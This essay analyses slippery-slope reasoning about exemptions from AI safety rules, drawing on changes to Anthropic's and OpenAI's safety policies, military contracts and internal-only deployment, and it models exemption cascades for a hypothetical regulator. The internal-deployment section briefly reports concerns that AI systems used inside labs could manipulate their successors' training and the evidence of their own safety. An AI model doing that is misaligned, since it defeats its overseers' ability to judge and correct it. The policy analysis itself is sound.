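OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for models that reach "High" or "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. The first version, from December 2023, had no exception based on competitors' actions. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it was responding to changes in frontier AI development. The exception is conditional, since it specifies in advance when OpenAI may depart from its usual requirements.

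Anthropic already had a similar clause in its policy, and the conditions in it have loosened with time.

| Policy | What rivals must have done | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Created an extreme emergency, for example a rogue state developing AI recklessly | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Passed a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, so that they pose a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
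| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing in particular, since the promise to delay applies only in the two situations above | Publish its reasoning, with approval from its board and an outside trust if the argument rests largely on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective |

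Anthropic's three rows come closest in these documents to the colleague's series. The company first treated the situation as a rare emergency, then as a foreseeable event, and then stopped promising to pause in a situation it thought likely enough to prepare for. The earlier clauses may have made the last step easier, because Anthropic could truthfully say that its promise had never been unconditional. But when it explained the rewrite, it cited competition and the lack of regulation rather than those clauses. Both pressures would have existed without any clause about rivals.

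They also explain OpenAI's clause well enough without assuming that one company copied another. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risks. A critic can reasonably ask what stops each company from pointing to the other to justify an exception. OpenAI's last condition helps a little, because two companies can't each stay more protective than the other, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

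OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. The hardest test so far came with Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for Astra's release and didn't lower its requirements to match a rival's.

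OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite began after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, and that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Rewriting safety rules as a model approaches their limit is grounds for suspicion, but adding an expensive safeguard is poor evidence that OpenAI was loosening them.

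Safety rules also depend on the people who apply them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

In September, OpenAI proposed going further, with a requirement that would apply well before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI is still working on a framework to turn this into a rule and describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

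### Correcting a rule or escaping it

Both companies wrote their first policies in 2023, when chatbots could do far less. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and says it will keep updating the policy as it learns more about what AI can do and how to make AI safe.

Some of Anthropic's changes fit that defence well. Its first policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't call for them, and made that level a checkpoint for further testing instead. Biology is another example. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

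Anthropic also says it could have kept its old structure and quietly defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It chose to change the policy openly because the quiet option would have undermined the policy's spirit. That is a fair point, and outsiders would have found the quiet option much harder to detect.

Critics reply that a promise to pause was valuable precisely because it might become hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now think such commitments are worthless from any AI company. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

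His question applies the precedent argument to companies instead of cases, and Anthropic's own theory gives it some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through competition. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If companies adopt each other's safety commitments that readily, they may also follow each other in weakening them. OpenAI mostly moved in the opposite direction in the following months, though, so there is little sign yet that it has followed Anthropic's example on pausing.

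We can test any such change by asking whether its reason would have persuaded people before the rule became inconvenient. The longer testing interval passes, since rushed tests were never a good idea. The insider carve-out is doubtful because of its timing. The end of the promise to pause is the hardest to judge. Anthropic dropped the promise before it had forced the company to stop, so Anthropic wasn't escaping an immediate burden. But competitors were already racing in 2023, and if Anthropic wanted its promise to depend on them, it could have written it that way from the start.

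In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold that makes a model "highly capable". The threshold now excludes cases where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't indicate. The definition is reasonable, but it also postpones the promises to delay and the duty to get outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, because both depend on the threshold.

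Some revisions loosened the policy, but one in April 2026 added oversight. It gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults on policy changes, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

### Military work

Companies also restrict what customers may do with their models. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency, suited its mission. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

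In 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law instead.

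Both companies revised their rules for all customers. Google gave its reasons at once, whereas OpenAI explained its change mainly after journalists noticed it. Google cited competition between countries and didn't mention OpenAI's change a year earlier, although having a rival that already sold to the military may have made the decision easier.

Anthropic's approach was closer to exemption. In June 2024 it announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use its model Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. The permitted uses had grown by February 2026, when Amodei said American defence and security agencies were using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations as well as intelligence.

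The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human deciding. It argued that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that it had no plans to use the models illegally for either purpose, and that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It threatened to cancel the contract and label the company a supply-chain risk.

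Amodei refused on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Secretary announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic still refused, and in March it sued. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

In this real case, Anthropic allowed several exceptions and then refused the next one. The colleague could point out that the first exceptions put Anthropic in that position, because once agencies relied on Claude, the Pentagon had more reason to demand wider use and Anthropic had more to lose by refusing. Both pressures resulted from the earlier exceptions, as in Volokh's account. But the official who favours the hospital group could reply that Anthropic had named its limits in advance, could explain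 why they differed from the uses it allowed, and held to them under far more pressure than a second hospital could apply.

Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause only two days before this refusal. The same executives loosened one rule and kept another, so how a company treats one of its rules may not reliably predict how it will treat the next.

Competition limited what Anthropic's refusal achieved. Within hours of the President's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified military work. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and after criticism it made the wording on surveillance more explicit. Critics doubted the protection because the contract still allowed lawful uses generally. Still, OpenAI felt it had to promise limits similar to Anthropic's in public, which it might not have done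 if Anthropic had agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether to release their best models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some people at the companies and in the wider research community were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

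A company that never releases a model doesn't need an exemption from a rule about release. The invented regulator's rule has the same gap, because it forbids releasing an untested model but doesn't cover using one. The hospital group could run its model in its own wards without permission, which might be a good compromise for a diagnostic model. But a developer that used the gap for a general model could give thousands of staff and automated agents access to a model more dangerous than any on sale.

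Keeping a model inside the company protects against misuse by outsiders, but not against harm from the model itself. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence of their own safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

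The companies' rules for internal use are lighter in some respects than their rules for public release. Since October 2024, Anthropic's ASL-3 rules have required intensive attempts to break the safeguards of any generally available system, while internal use needs only access controls and monitoring. This exception predates the present debate by two years. Anthropic's 2026 policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so the public may learn of the danger only after staff have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate stages of protection, with isolated environments during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model.

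On 30 November, Amodei announced several restraints that the policy didn't require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. It had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of its alignment work. Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted this. Critics who expected Anthropic to make no major sacrifices after February have to explain that delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" in so close a race.

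One of the new measures briefly restricts how Anthropic itself can use a model before anyone outside the company has it. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Supporters of internal-only use would probably say that it should last only until the safeguards catch up. But an unreleased model can help build a stronger one, which may be even harder to release. The growing gap between what the models can do and how well people can control them would keep this going, even without a precedent. A rule that covered only release would never apply to these models, however many were built.

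Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. The version of the policy in force on 2 December dates from July and doesn't include the 14-day wait, so Anthropic could end the wait without exempting itself from any rule.

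## Estimating the chance of a cascade

The regulator can't learn where its own exemption will lead from other agencies' records or AI companies' policies, so it has to estimate. Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation where decision A, which you might like, ends up "materially increasing the probability" that others will make decision B, which you oppose. He divides the choice into three questions: how much you like A, how much you dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to B.

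Even if A4 is quite likely, that is a reason to turn down the hospital group only if exempting it would make A4 more likely. Volokh notes that England, New York City and Australia all registered guns and later confiscated some, but he says nobody can be sure that registration helped to cause this. To find out, we would need to know how likely confiscation would have been without a register.

### A test for the exemption

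Suppose the exemption brings a benefit *b* and A4 would cause a loss *L*, measured in the same units. Write P(A4 | grant) for the probability of A4 if the regulator grants the exemption, and P(A4 | refuse) for its probability if the regulator refuses. The regulator can then expect:

- *b* − P(A4 | grant) × *L* from granting;
- −P(A4 | refuse) × *L* from refusing.

Refusing is better when

(P(A4 | grant) − P(A4 | refuse)) × *L* > *b*.

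The expression in brackets is the counterfactual difference, the amount by which granting the exemption raises the chance of A4. The inequality is Mayo's test in symbols.

In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) judge an argument by how likely B is given A and how bad B would be, leaving out the second probability. When they asked 60 students to rate arguments on subjects such as identity cards and euthanasia, the students found an argument more convincing if B seemed likelier or worse. Both factors are sensible to consider, but anyone who considers only the chance of B after A will blame A for outcomes that would have happened anyway.

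Some people who model AI risks do make the subtraction. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk from cyber attackers who use little or no AI, and then how much AI adds to it. The regulator could likewise start by asking what will happen to its rule if it refuses the exemption.

### The hospital group's numbers

All the numbers below are invented. Each link's probability assumes that the regulator has already taken the step before.

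| Link | Probability of the link | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A0 to A1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A1 to A2 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| A2 to A3 | 0.4 | 0.224 |
| A3 to A4 | 0.5 | 0.112 |

The figure for the last link allows for lobbying as well as precedent.

If the regulator refuses the hospital group, somebody else might still start the same series. If the chance that the rule collapses anyway is 0.03, granting the exemption raises the chance of collapse by 0.112 − 0.03 = 0.082. With a loss of 100 and a benefit of 5, the expected added loss is 8.2, which is more than the benefit, so the regulator should refuse.

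Now suppose the official words the exemption more narrowly, stating that it depends only on what the model can output and not on who the buyers are. A developer at A3, whose only argument is that its customers are careful, could no longer cite the hospital group's exemption. If this cuts the third link to 0.15, the product falls to 0.042 and the difference to 0.012. The regulator now compares 1.2 with 5 and should grant the exemption.

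The colleague could object that a regulator that reached A3 despite that wording would have shown little respect for its own decisions, so the last link's probability should be higher. That is a fair point, but even at 0.8, the product would be about 0.067 and the expected loss 3.7, still less than 5.

### What the weakest link does

The probability of the colleague's first chain can be at most 0.4, the probability of its third link, however sure he is of the other links. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) call this limit the conjunction rule in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*.

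This makes the weakest link the best place to attack his argument. With a loss of 100, a benefit of 5 and a 0.03 chance of collapse after a refusal, his argument succeeds only if the probability of the whole chain is above 0.08. The hospital group would therefore win if it could show that any one link had a probability below 0.08, even if the other three were certain. If the other links have the probabilities in the table, it only has to show that the third is below about 0.29.

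The regulator should look for the link whose probability it can halve with the fewest drawbacks, which is not always the weakest link. Halving any link's probability halves the product, so cutting the first from 0.8 to 0.4 does as much as cutting the third from 0.4 to 0.2. To halve the first, the regulator might have to turn away hospitals with good cases. It might halve the second by publishing a definition of "medical". Unlike narrowing the third link, that would also keep some research models from going out untested.

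If the colleague ends his chain at A3, the chance of reaching the bad outcome doubles, from 0.112 to 0.224. If the chance of reaching it after a refusal also doubles, his argument becomes stronger as long as A3 is more than half as bad as A4.

This arithmetic is worth doing on paper because intuitive estimates of combined chances can be too high. Nilsson and colleagues had 29 students learn the proportions of marbles in five boxes by watching samples, then estimate the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. The students' estimates were on average 0.18 too high, and about half broke the conjunction rule. More practice with the boxes barely changed the overestimates, though memory aids reduced them in a second experiment. Most of the students seemed to be taking a kind of average instead of multiplying. Someone who averaged the colleague's four links in this way might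 feel that A4 was about as likely as not.

### Multiplying many cautious guesses

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a cascade look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky warns in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that you can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying.

His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each. Trump had passed four of them by late March, according to the reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at about 75%.

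Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way tend to make three mistakes, and the hospital group could make all of them. It might estimate the probability of the last link for today's regulator instead of for one that has already exempted general models for research customers. It might overlook other routes, such as the regulator skipping research models and going straight from A1 to A3. And it might give every step a moderate probability because a high one sounds overconfident.

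The third mistake gets worse as the number of steps grows. Suppose the group's lawyer splits each link into three steps: somebody applies, the applicant gives a plausible reason, and an official accepts it. For the twelve probabilities to multiply to 0.112, each would have to be about 0.83. If a cautious person gives each step 0.7, the product is 0.014. The exemption would then appear to make A4 less likely than a refusal would, only because the lawyer split the chain into more steps.

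Overlooked routes cause less error in the test than in a forecast of A4. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the legislature repeals the rule, whatever the regulator decides about the hospital group. The chance of ending up without the rule rises to about 0.20 after a grant and 0.13 after a refusal, but the difference falls only slightly, from 0.082 to 0.074. A shortcut that opens only if the regulator grants A0 would increase the difference, so the colleague can add it.

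Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should reason in stages at all goes too far. He had also attacked a blogger's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death would ever be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger, jefftk (2016), replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had wanted the answer to be high. He admitted that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, but pointed out that businesses do well by estimating sales in stages, from the first website visit to the final payment. A forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

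Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the chance of a catastrophe from AI as a chain of conditional probabilities, but adds that using very few premises can hide how many things have to go right. If the colleague just says that A4 has "maybe a one in three chance", he may not have noticed that A4 requires four separate decisions. To address this problem, Carlsmith restated his argument with fewer premises, and again as an argument that things will be fine, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. The regulator could likewise ask for the chance of A4 directly, then in two steps, then in four, and if the answers disagree, at least one is wrong.

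Saying that the probabilities are conditional may not be enough. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages, each of which he said was conditional on the ones before, and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will cause human extinction or something close to it. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, thought Bentham's Bulldog had still made all three of Yudkowsky's mistakes. Harms also showed that the method can make a disaster look likely. If you give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, without thinking about any particular year, you get a 63% chance of extinction.

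The colleague could make this mistake too, by arguing that a regulator with a 98% chance of refusing each of fifty applicants has a 64% chance of letting at least one through. A regulator that has turned down forty applicants is probably strict, so the forty-first should expect a worse chance than the first.

### Links that share a cause

The same regulator decides at every link, under much the same political pressure. Suppose that each of the four links has a probability of 0.9 in a lax political climate and 0.3 in a strict one, and that the two climates are equally likely. The average probability of a link is 0.6, and 0.6⁴ is about 0.13, but the chance of reaching A4 is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, which is about 0.33.

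The short calculation goes wrong because each exemption is evidence about the climate.

| Point in the series | Chance that the climate is lax | Chance of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before A1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After A1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After A2 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| After A3 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Multiplying the entries in the last column gives 0.33. These entries are the conditional probabilities that Yudkowsky says people fail to imagine, and they rise even though no exemption has made the regulator more lenient.

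Engineers and AI researchers face the same problem when they estimate the chance that several safeguards will all fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail one time in ten. Dung and Mai discuss a shared cause of failure that could also weaken every link in the hospital series, namely that developers may be unwilling to pay for safety.

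The correlation can be strong. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of AI agents that ran on the same model. One agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. In some pairs the first agent handed its work to the second, so one failure could have caused the other, much as one exemption might cause another. But two agents with no way to communicate also tended to fail together, which points to a shared cause.

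Even a rare shared cause of failure can matter, according to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose the regulator has two officials check every exemption, and each independently misses 1% of the bad ones. Both should miss the same bad exemption once in 10,000. If a minister pressures both into approving one bad exemption in every thousand, they will let through about eleven of every 10,000 bad exemptions.

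A shared cause makes A4 more likely, which seems to help the colleague, but it also means that refusing the hospital group prevents less, because in a lax climate another applicant would probably get an exemption soon afterwards. Suppose that after a refusal the chance of A4 is still 0.6 in a lax climate and practically zero in a strict one. The overall chance is then 0.30 after a refusal and 0.33 after a grant. Granting the exemption adds only 0.032, so the regulator compares an added expected loss of 3.2 with 5 and should grant it, even though the chance of reaching A4 is then one in three. Corner and colleagues' measure leaves out what happens after a refusal, so it would give an expected loss of 33 and make the colleague's argument very strong.

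But the result depends heavily on the 0.6. If it were 0.5, the difference would again be 0.082 and the regulator should refuse. So the official and her colleague could agree about the climate and all four links and still reach opposite decisions if they disagreed about what the next applicant would do after a refusal.

### Starting from past cases

The colleague's 0.112 came from his own judgment, and the regulator can check it against experience. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's estimate as a starting belief and adjust it as data come in. It also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure, so an official who has just read about Challenger should probably lower her first guess.

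To combine the two, the colleague has to say how confident he is in his estimate. Suppose he is about as confident as if he had watched ten first exemptions, of which 1.12 became cascades. A researcher then follows twenty first exemptions from comparable rules, and one becomes a cascade. The combined figure is 2.12 cascades in thirty cases, or about 0.07. The difference falls to 0.041, and the regulator should grant the exemption, though the decision is close. If the colleague were as confident as if he had watched fifty cases, the combined figure would be about 0.094 and the regulator should refuse.

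The researcher has to choose the twenty cases without regard to how they turned out. She also needs some in which the regulator refused the first request, because the test compares two probabilities.

Past cases can probably supply a base rate for the link from A0 to A1, but the estimate for the last link will still rest mostly on judgment.

### Giving a range

Assigning a single probability to each link in the chain suggests more precision than anyone has. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times and reports the spread of results.

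A small version can be worked out by hand. Each link gets a low and a high value with the same average as before: 0.7 or 0.9 for the first, 0.5 or 0.9 for the second, 0.2 or 0.6 for the third, and 0.3 or 0.7 for the fourth. The products of the sixteen combinations range from 0.021 to 0.34, and nine are above 0.08, the point at which the regulator should refuse. With the narrower wording, which changes the third link's values to 0.05 or 0.25, only two of the sixteen are above 0.08.

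The average of the first sixteen is still 0.112, so a regulator that had to decide today should still refuse the broadly worded exemption. But that decision would be nearly as likely to be wrong as right, and a month of research on the third link could easily change it. The regulator has much less reason to wait if the wording is narrower, because nearly every combination then leads to the same decision. The sixteen combinations treat the links as independent, though. If a lax climate raised the probability of every link together, high products would be more common.

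The range should come from more than one person. Across fifteen studies, Anderson (2025) found in *And the Next Thing You Know* that political conservatives were more inclined than liberals to accept slippery-slope arguments, apparently because they relied more on intuition. In one study, participants estimated how likely the chains of events were, and conservatives gave somewhat higher figures. Most of the arguments concerned everyday matters such as dieting and lateness, so the result may not apply to officials who know their agency well. It is still a good reason to ask people with different outlooks, and to have them write down their numbers before they hear anyone else's.

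### When the numbers are too soft

AI risk modellers probably can't estimate this chance much better than the regulator can. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on the best methods. It describes one framework that gives risk levels in bands, with the assumptions written out, instead of single probabilities. Bands would often be enough to decide the hospital group's request. With a loss twenty times the benefit, the regulator only has to judge whether granting the exemption raises the chance of A4 by more or less than five percentage points.

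That threshold depends on the loss, which is also an invented number. If the loss from A4 were ten times larger, at 1,000, the threshold would fall to half a percentage point. The regulator should then refuse even the narrowly worded exemption, because a difference of 0.012 would mean an expected loss of 12, against a benefit of 5. The colleague may well think that 1,000 is closer to the truth, since A4 could let somebody build a biological weapon. The hospital group could reply that releasing a model untested might not lead to an attack, so he should multiply the loss by the chance that it does.

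If the loss were 100,000, the threshold would be 0.00005, and nobody can estimate the probability of a political outcome that precisely. Nobody could even be sure that the difference was positive. Volokh acknowledges that some slopes seem "slippery both ways", and refusing the hospital group might anger enough hospitals and patients to get the whole rule repealed. If the true difference could as easily be −0.001 as +0.001, multiplying by 100,000 gives an expected loss of 100, from refusing in the first case and from granting in the second. Either side could present its figure as overwhelming, and the regulator would have no good reason to believe one over the other.

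## Refusing, granting with limits, or changing the rule

The hospital group needs an answer even if nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a cascade. Volokh describes two ways to respond to a tempting first step. We can refuse it, like James Madison, who thought it "proper to take alarm at the first experiment on our liberties", or we can take the benefit and trust people to avoid the bad step later. Besides refusing the exemption, the regulator can grant it with limits that make later exemptions less likely, or amend the rule for every developer in the same position.

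Refusing is best when a mistake would cause serious, lasting harm and the applicant can offer nothing to replace the test. An exemption with limits suits an urgent request when few other applicants share its reasons. If many developers could truthfully give the same reasons, the regulator should probably change the rule, or it will have to decide the same case repeatedly.

### What a refusal costs

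The most obvious harm of refusing is that patients go without the model's benefits while it waits for testing. *Recital 130* of the EU AI Act says that getting new technology to people quickly can be crucial for their health and safety, and gives this as a reason to let authorities allow some AI systems onto the market before anyone has assessed them. The harm depends on the length of the delay, which could be two weeks or a year, so the official should ask how long the testers' queue is and how many patients the model would help in that time.

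A rule that allows no exceptions also gives everyone it hurts a reason to attack the rule itself. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman use the age of majority as an example. Eighteen is arbitrary, but a Californian aged fourteen or older who lives apart from her parents and manages her own money can ask a court to treat her as an adult. They think this "safety valve" makes the arbitrary age easier to defend.

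Judges sometimes reject an official's refusal to make any exceptions. The US government argued that it could not let a small religious group drink a hallucinogenic tea because drug law allowed no exceptions. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled for the group and called the government's argument "the classic rejoinder of bureaucrats throughout history" (quoted in Nielson 2018, *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law*). But the religious group could rely on a religious freedom statute, and the hospital group has no similar law to support its request.

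Refusing an exemption doesn't always lose the whole benefit. Nielson surveyed nine US agencies about their exemptions. The mine safety agency received 64 petitions in 2014 and granted 23 at least in part. Some mines withdrew their petitions after finding another way to do what they wanted. The hospital group might find that a smaller model, trained below the threshold, reads scans nearly as well.

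### The case for allowing no exceptions

"Test every model above the threshold" is a bright line that testers, developers and journalists can all see. If somebody crosses it, each of them can object and expect the others to object too. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about poison gas. Armies can tacitly agree to use no gas, but to agree on using some, they would have to settle how much, where and against whom. Once the regulator exempts one model, people who agreed on "no untested models" have to agree on which untested models to allow.

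A rule without exceptions can also protect people from their own later reasoning. *Living on a Slippery Slope* describes Bob, an alcoholic who hasn't had a drink for two years and asks his counsellor whether he may have one at an office party. She tells him not to drink even once. Bob will be worst at judging exceptions when he most wants one, and an official may be worst at it when a minister is pressing for an exemption.

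An arbitrary line can still work. Rizzo and Whitman report that the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished reasonable stopping points from effective ones. A fourteen-day limit on experiments is effective because anyone can count the days, though little changes on the fifteenth. Distinguishing a patient ending his own life from a doctor ending it is reasonable, but hard to apply when the patient can't move. A threshold of computing power is like the fourteen-day limit because it can be measured, even if little changes when a system crosses it.

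The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" for following a rule when doing so defeats its purpose. The testing rule exists to catch models that could help an attacker. If the diagnostic model can't, testing it delays patients' access without protecting anyone. Nielson borrows Judge Stephanos Bibas's example of a ban on knives in schools, which makes sense for an adult with a switchblade but not for a child who has brought a kitchen knife to cut a birthday cake.

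Smart's objection is hard to answer if the official knows the model is harmless. Usually she only believes it, and the applicant is asking to skip the test she would need to find out. Suppose twenty developers apply, and one of them has a dangerous model. Exempting a harmless model does 5 units of good, exempting the dangerous one would do 1,000 units of harm, and she recognises the dangerous model nine times in ten. If she exempts every model that looks harmless, she gains 95 from the nineteen harmless models and has an expected loss of 100 from the dangerous one. She would do slightly better to refuse all twenty. If she recognised the dangerous model nineteen times in twenty, the expected loss would fall to 50, and she should decide case by case.

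The argument for allowing no exceptions is therefore strongest where officials are least able to judge a model without the test. If a model can only return names from a fixed list of diseases, an official can learn a good deal about it by looking at how it is built. She can't do that with a general model, so the regulator has good reason to allow no exceptions at A3 and A4 even if it allows some at A0.

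Rizzo and Whitman suggest, as a compromise, presuming that the rule applies unless the applicant proves otherwise. In their example, a state may not execute a murderer with an IQ of 70 or less. A prosecutor could argue that 70 is hardly different from 71, and the cutoff might gradually fall. If the law only presumes that a person with an IQ of 70 is intellectually disabled, the prosecutor has to prove that this defendant isn't, and the closeness of the two numbers doesn't prove that. A drug company would fail for the same reason if it could say only that its model resembles the hospital group's. The compromise fails if officials treat each exemption they grant as a precedent for a slightly weaker case.

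### Limits on an exemption

An agency can grant many exemptions and still refuse others. After the general drone rule appeared in August 2016, the FAA received more than 16,000 further requests. By the time of Nielson's survey, it had granted about a quarter of them and denied nearly half. Limits written into an exemption make later refusals easier, though each limit weakens particular links in the slippery-slope argument and can fail in its own way.

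*A narrow written reason* mainly weakens the link from A1 to A2. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required American phone companies to offer handsets that worked with hearing aids by a deadline, and many missed it. The FCC excused a lot of them but refused those it thought hadn't tried hard enough. A court upheld the refusals because the FCC had explained the difference. In another case, the FCC excused a complainant who filed late after getting the fees wrong. It lost in court because it hadn't shown what was special about the circumstances.

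A reason can also fail because people read it too broadly. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) report three experiments suggesting that slopes work by changing where people think a category ends. The more alike the first and last cases are, the more likely people are to put them in the same category. This is another reason to describe the diagnostic model's outputs instead of using the word "medical".

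*An expiry date* helps with every link after the first, because the regulator has to decide again when it knows more, and a lapsed exemption is awkward to cite as a precedent. Congress limits waivers from the US trucking regulator to three months. The danger is that renewal becomes routine. Nielson found that almost half of the roughly 1,800 requests a year for waivers of hazardous materials rules were for renewals. Some exemptions also can't really expire. The mine safety agency's are usually permanent because they involve physical changes to a mine. Similarly, a regulator couldn't recall an AI model once copies were on the internet.

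Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority allow a high-risk system onto the market for exceptional reasons, including the protection of life and health, but only for a limited period while the normal assessment goes on. Medical devices are covered by the exemptions in their own laws instead, so a European hospital group couldn't rely on this article. The design is still worth copying because the system still has to be assessed.

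*A cap on numbers* weakens the link from A0 to A1 and keeps the regulator from exempting more models than it can watch. Only Congress can raise the American limit on exempted vehicles, but a regulator can more easily raise a cap it set itself. If the cap is five, the sixth hospital to apply will say that its case is as good as the fifth's, and the official will have no reason to refuse except the cap.

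*A substitute safeguard* helps most with the last two links, where the applicants can offer only their customers' good character. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, an applicant must explain why an exemption would not reduce safety, or how it would keep people at least as safe as the rule does. But a substitute can be much weaker than what it replaces. The mine safety agency once required a new type of emergency breathing device that manufacturers couldn't deliver in time, so it agreed not to penalise mines that could show they had ordered one. The orders proved good faith but did not protect miners while they waited for the devices.

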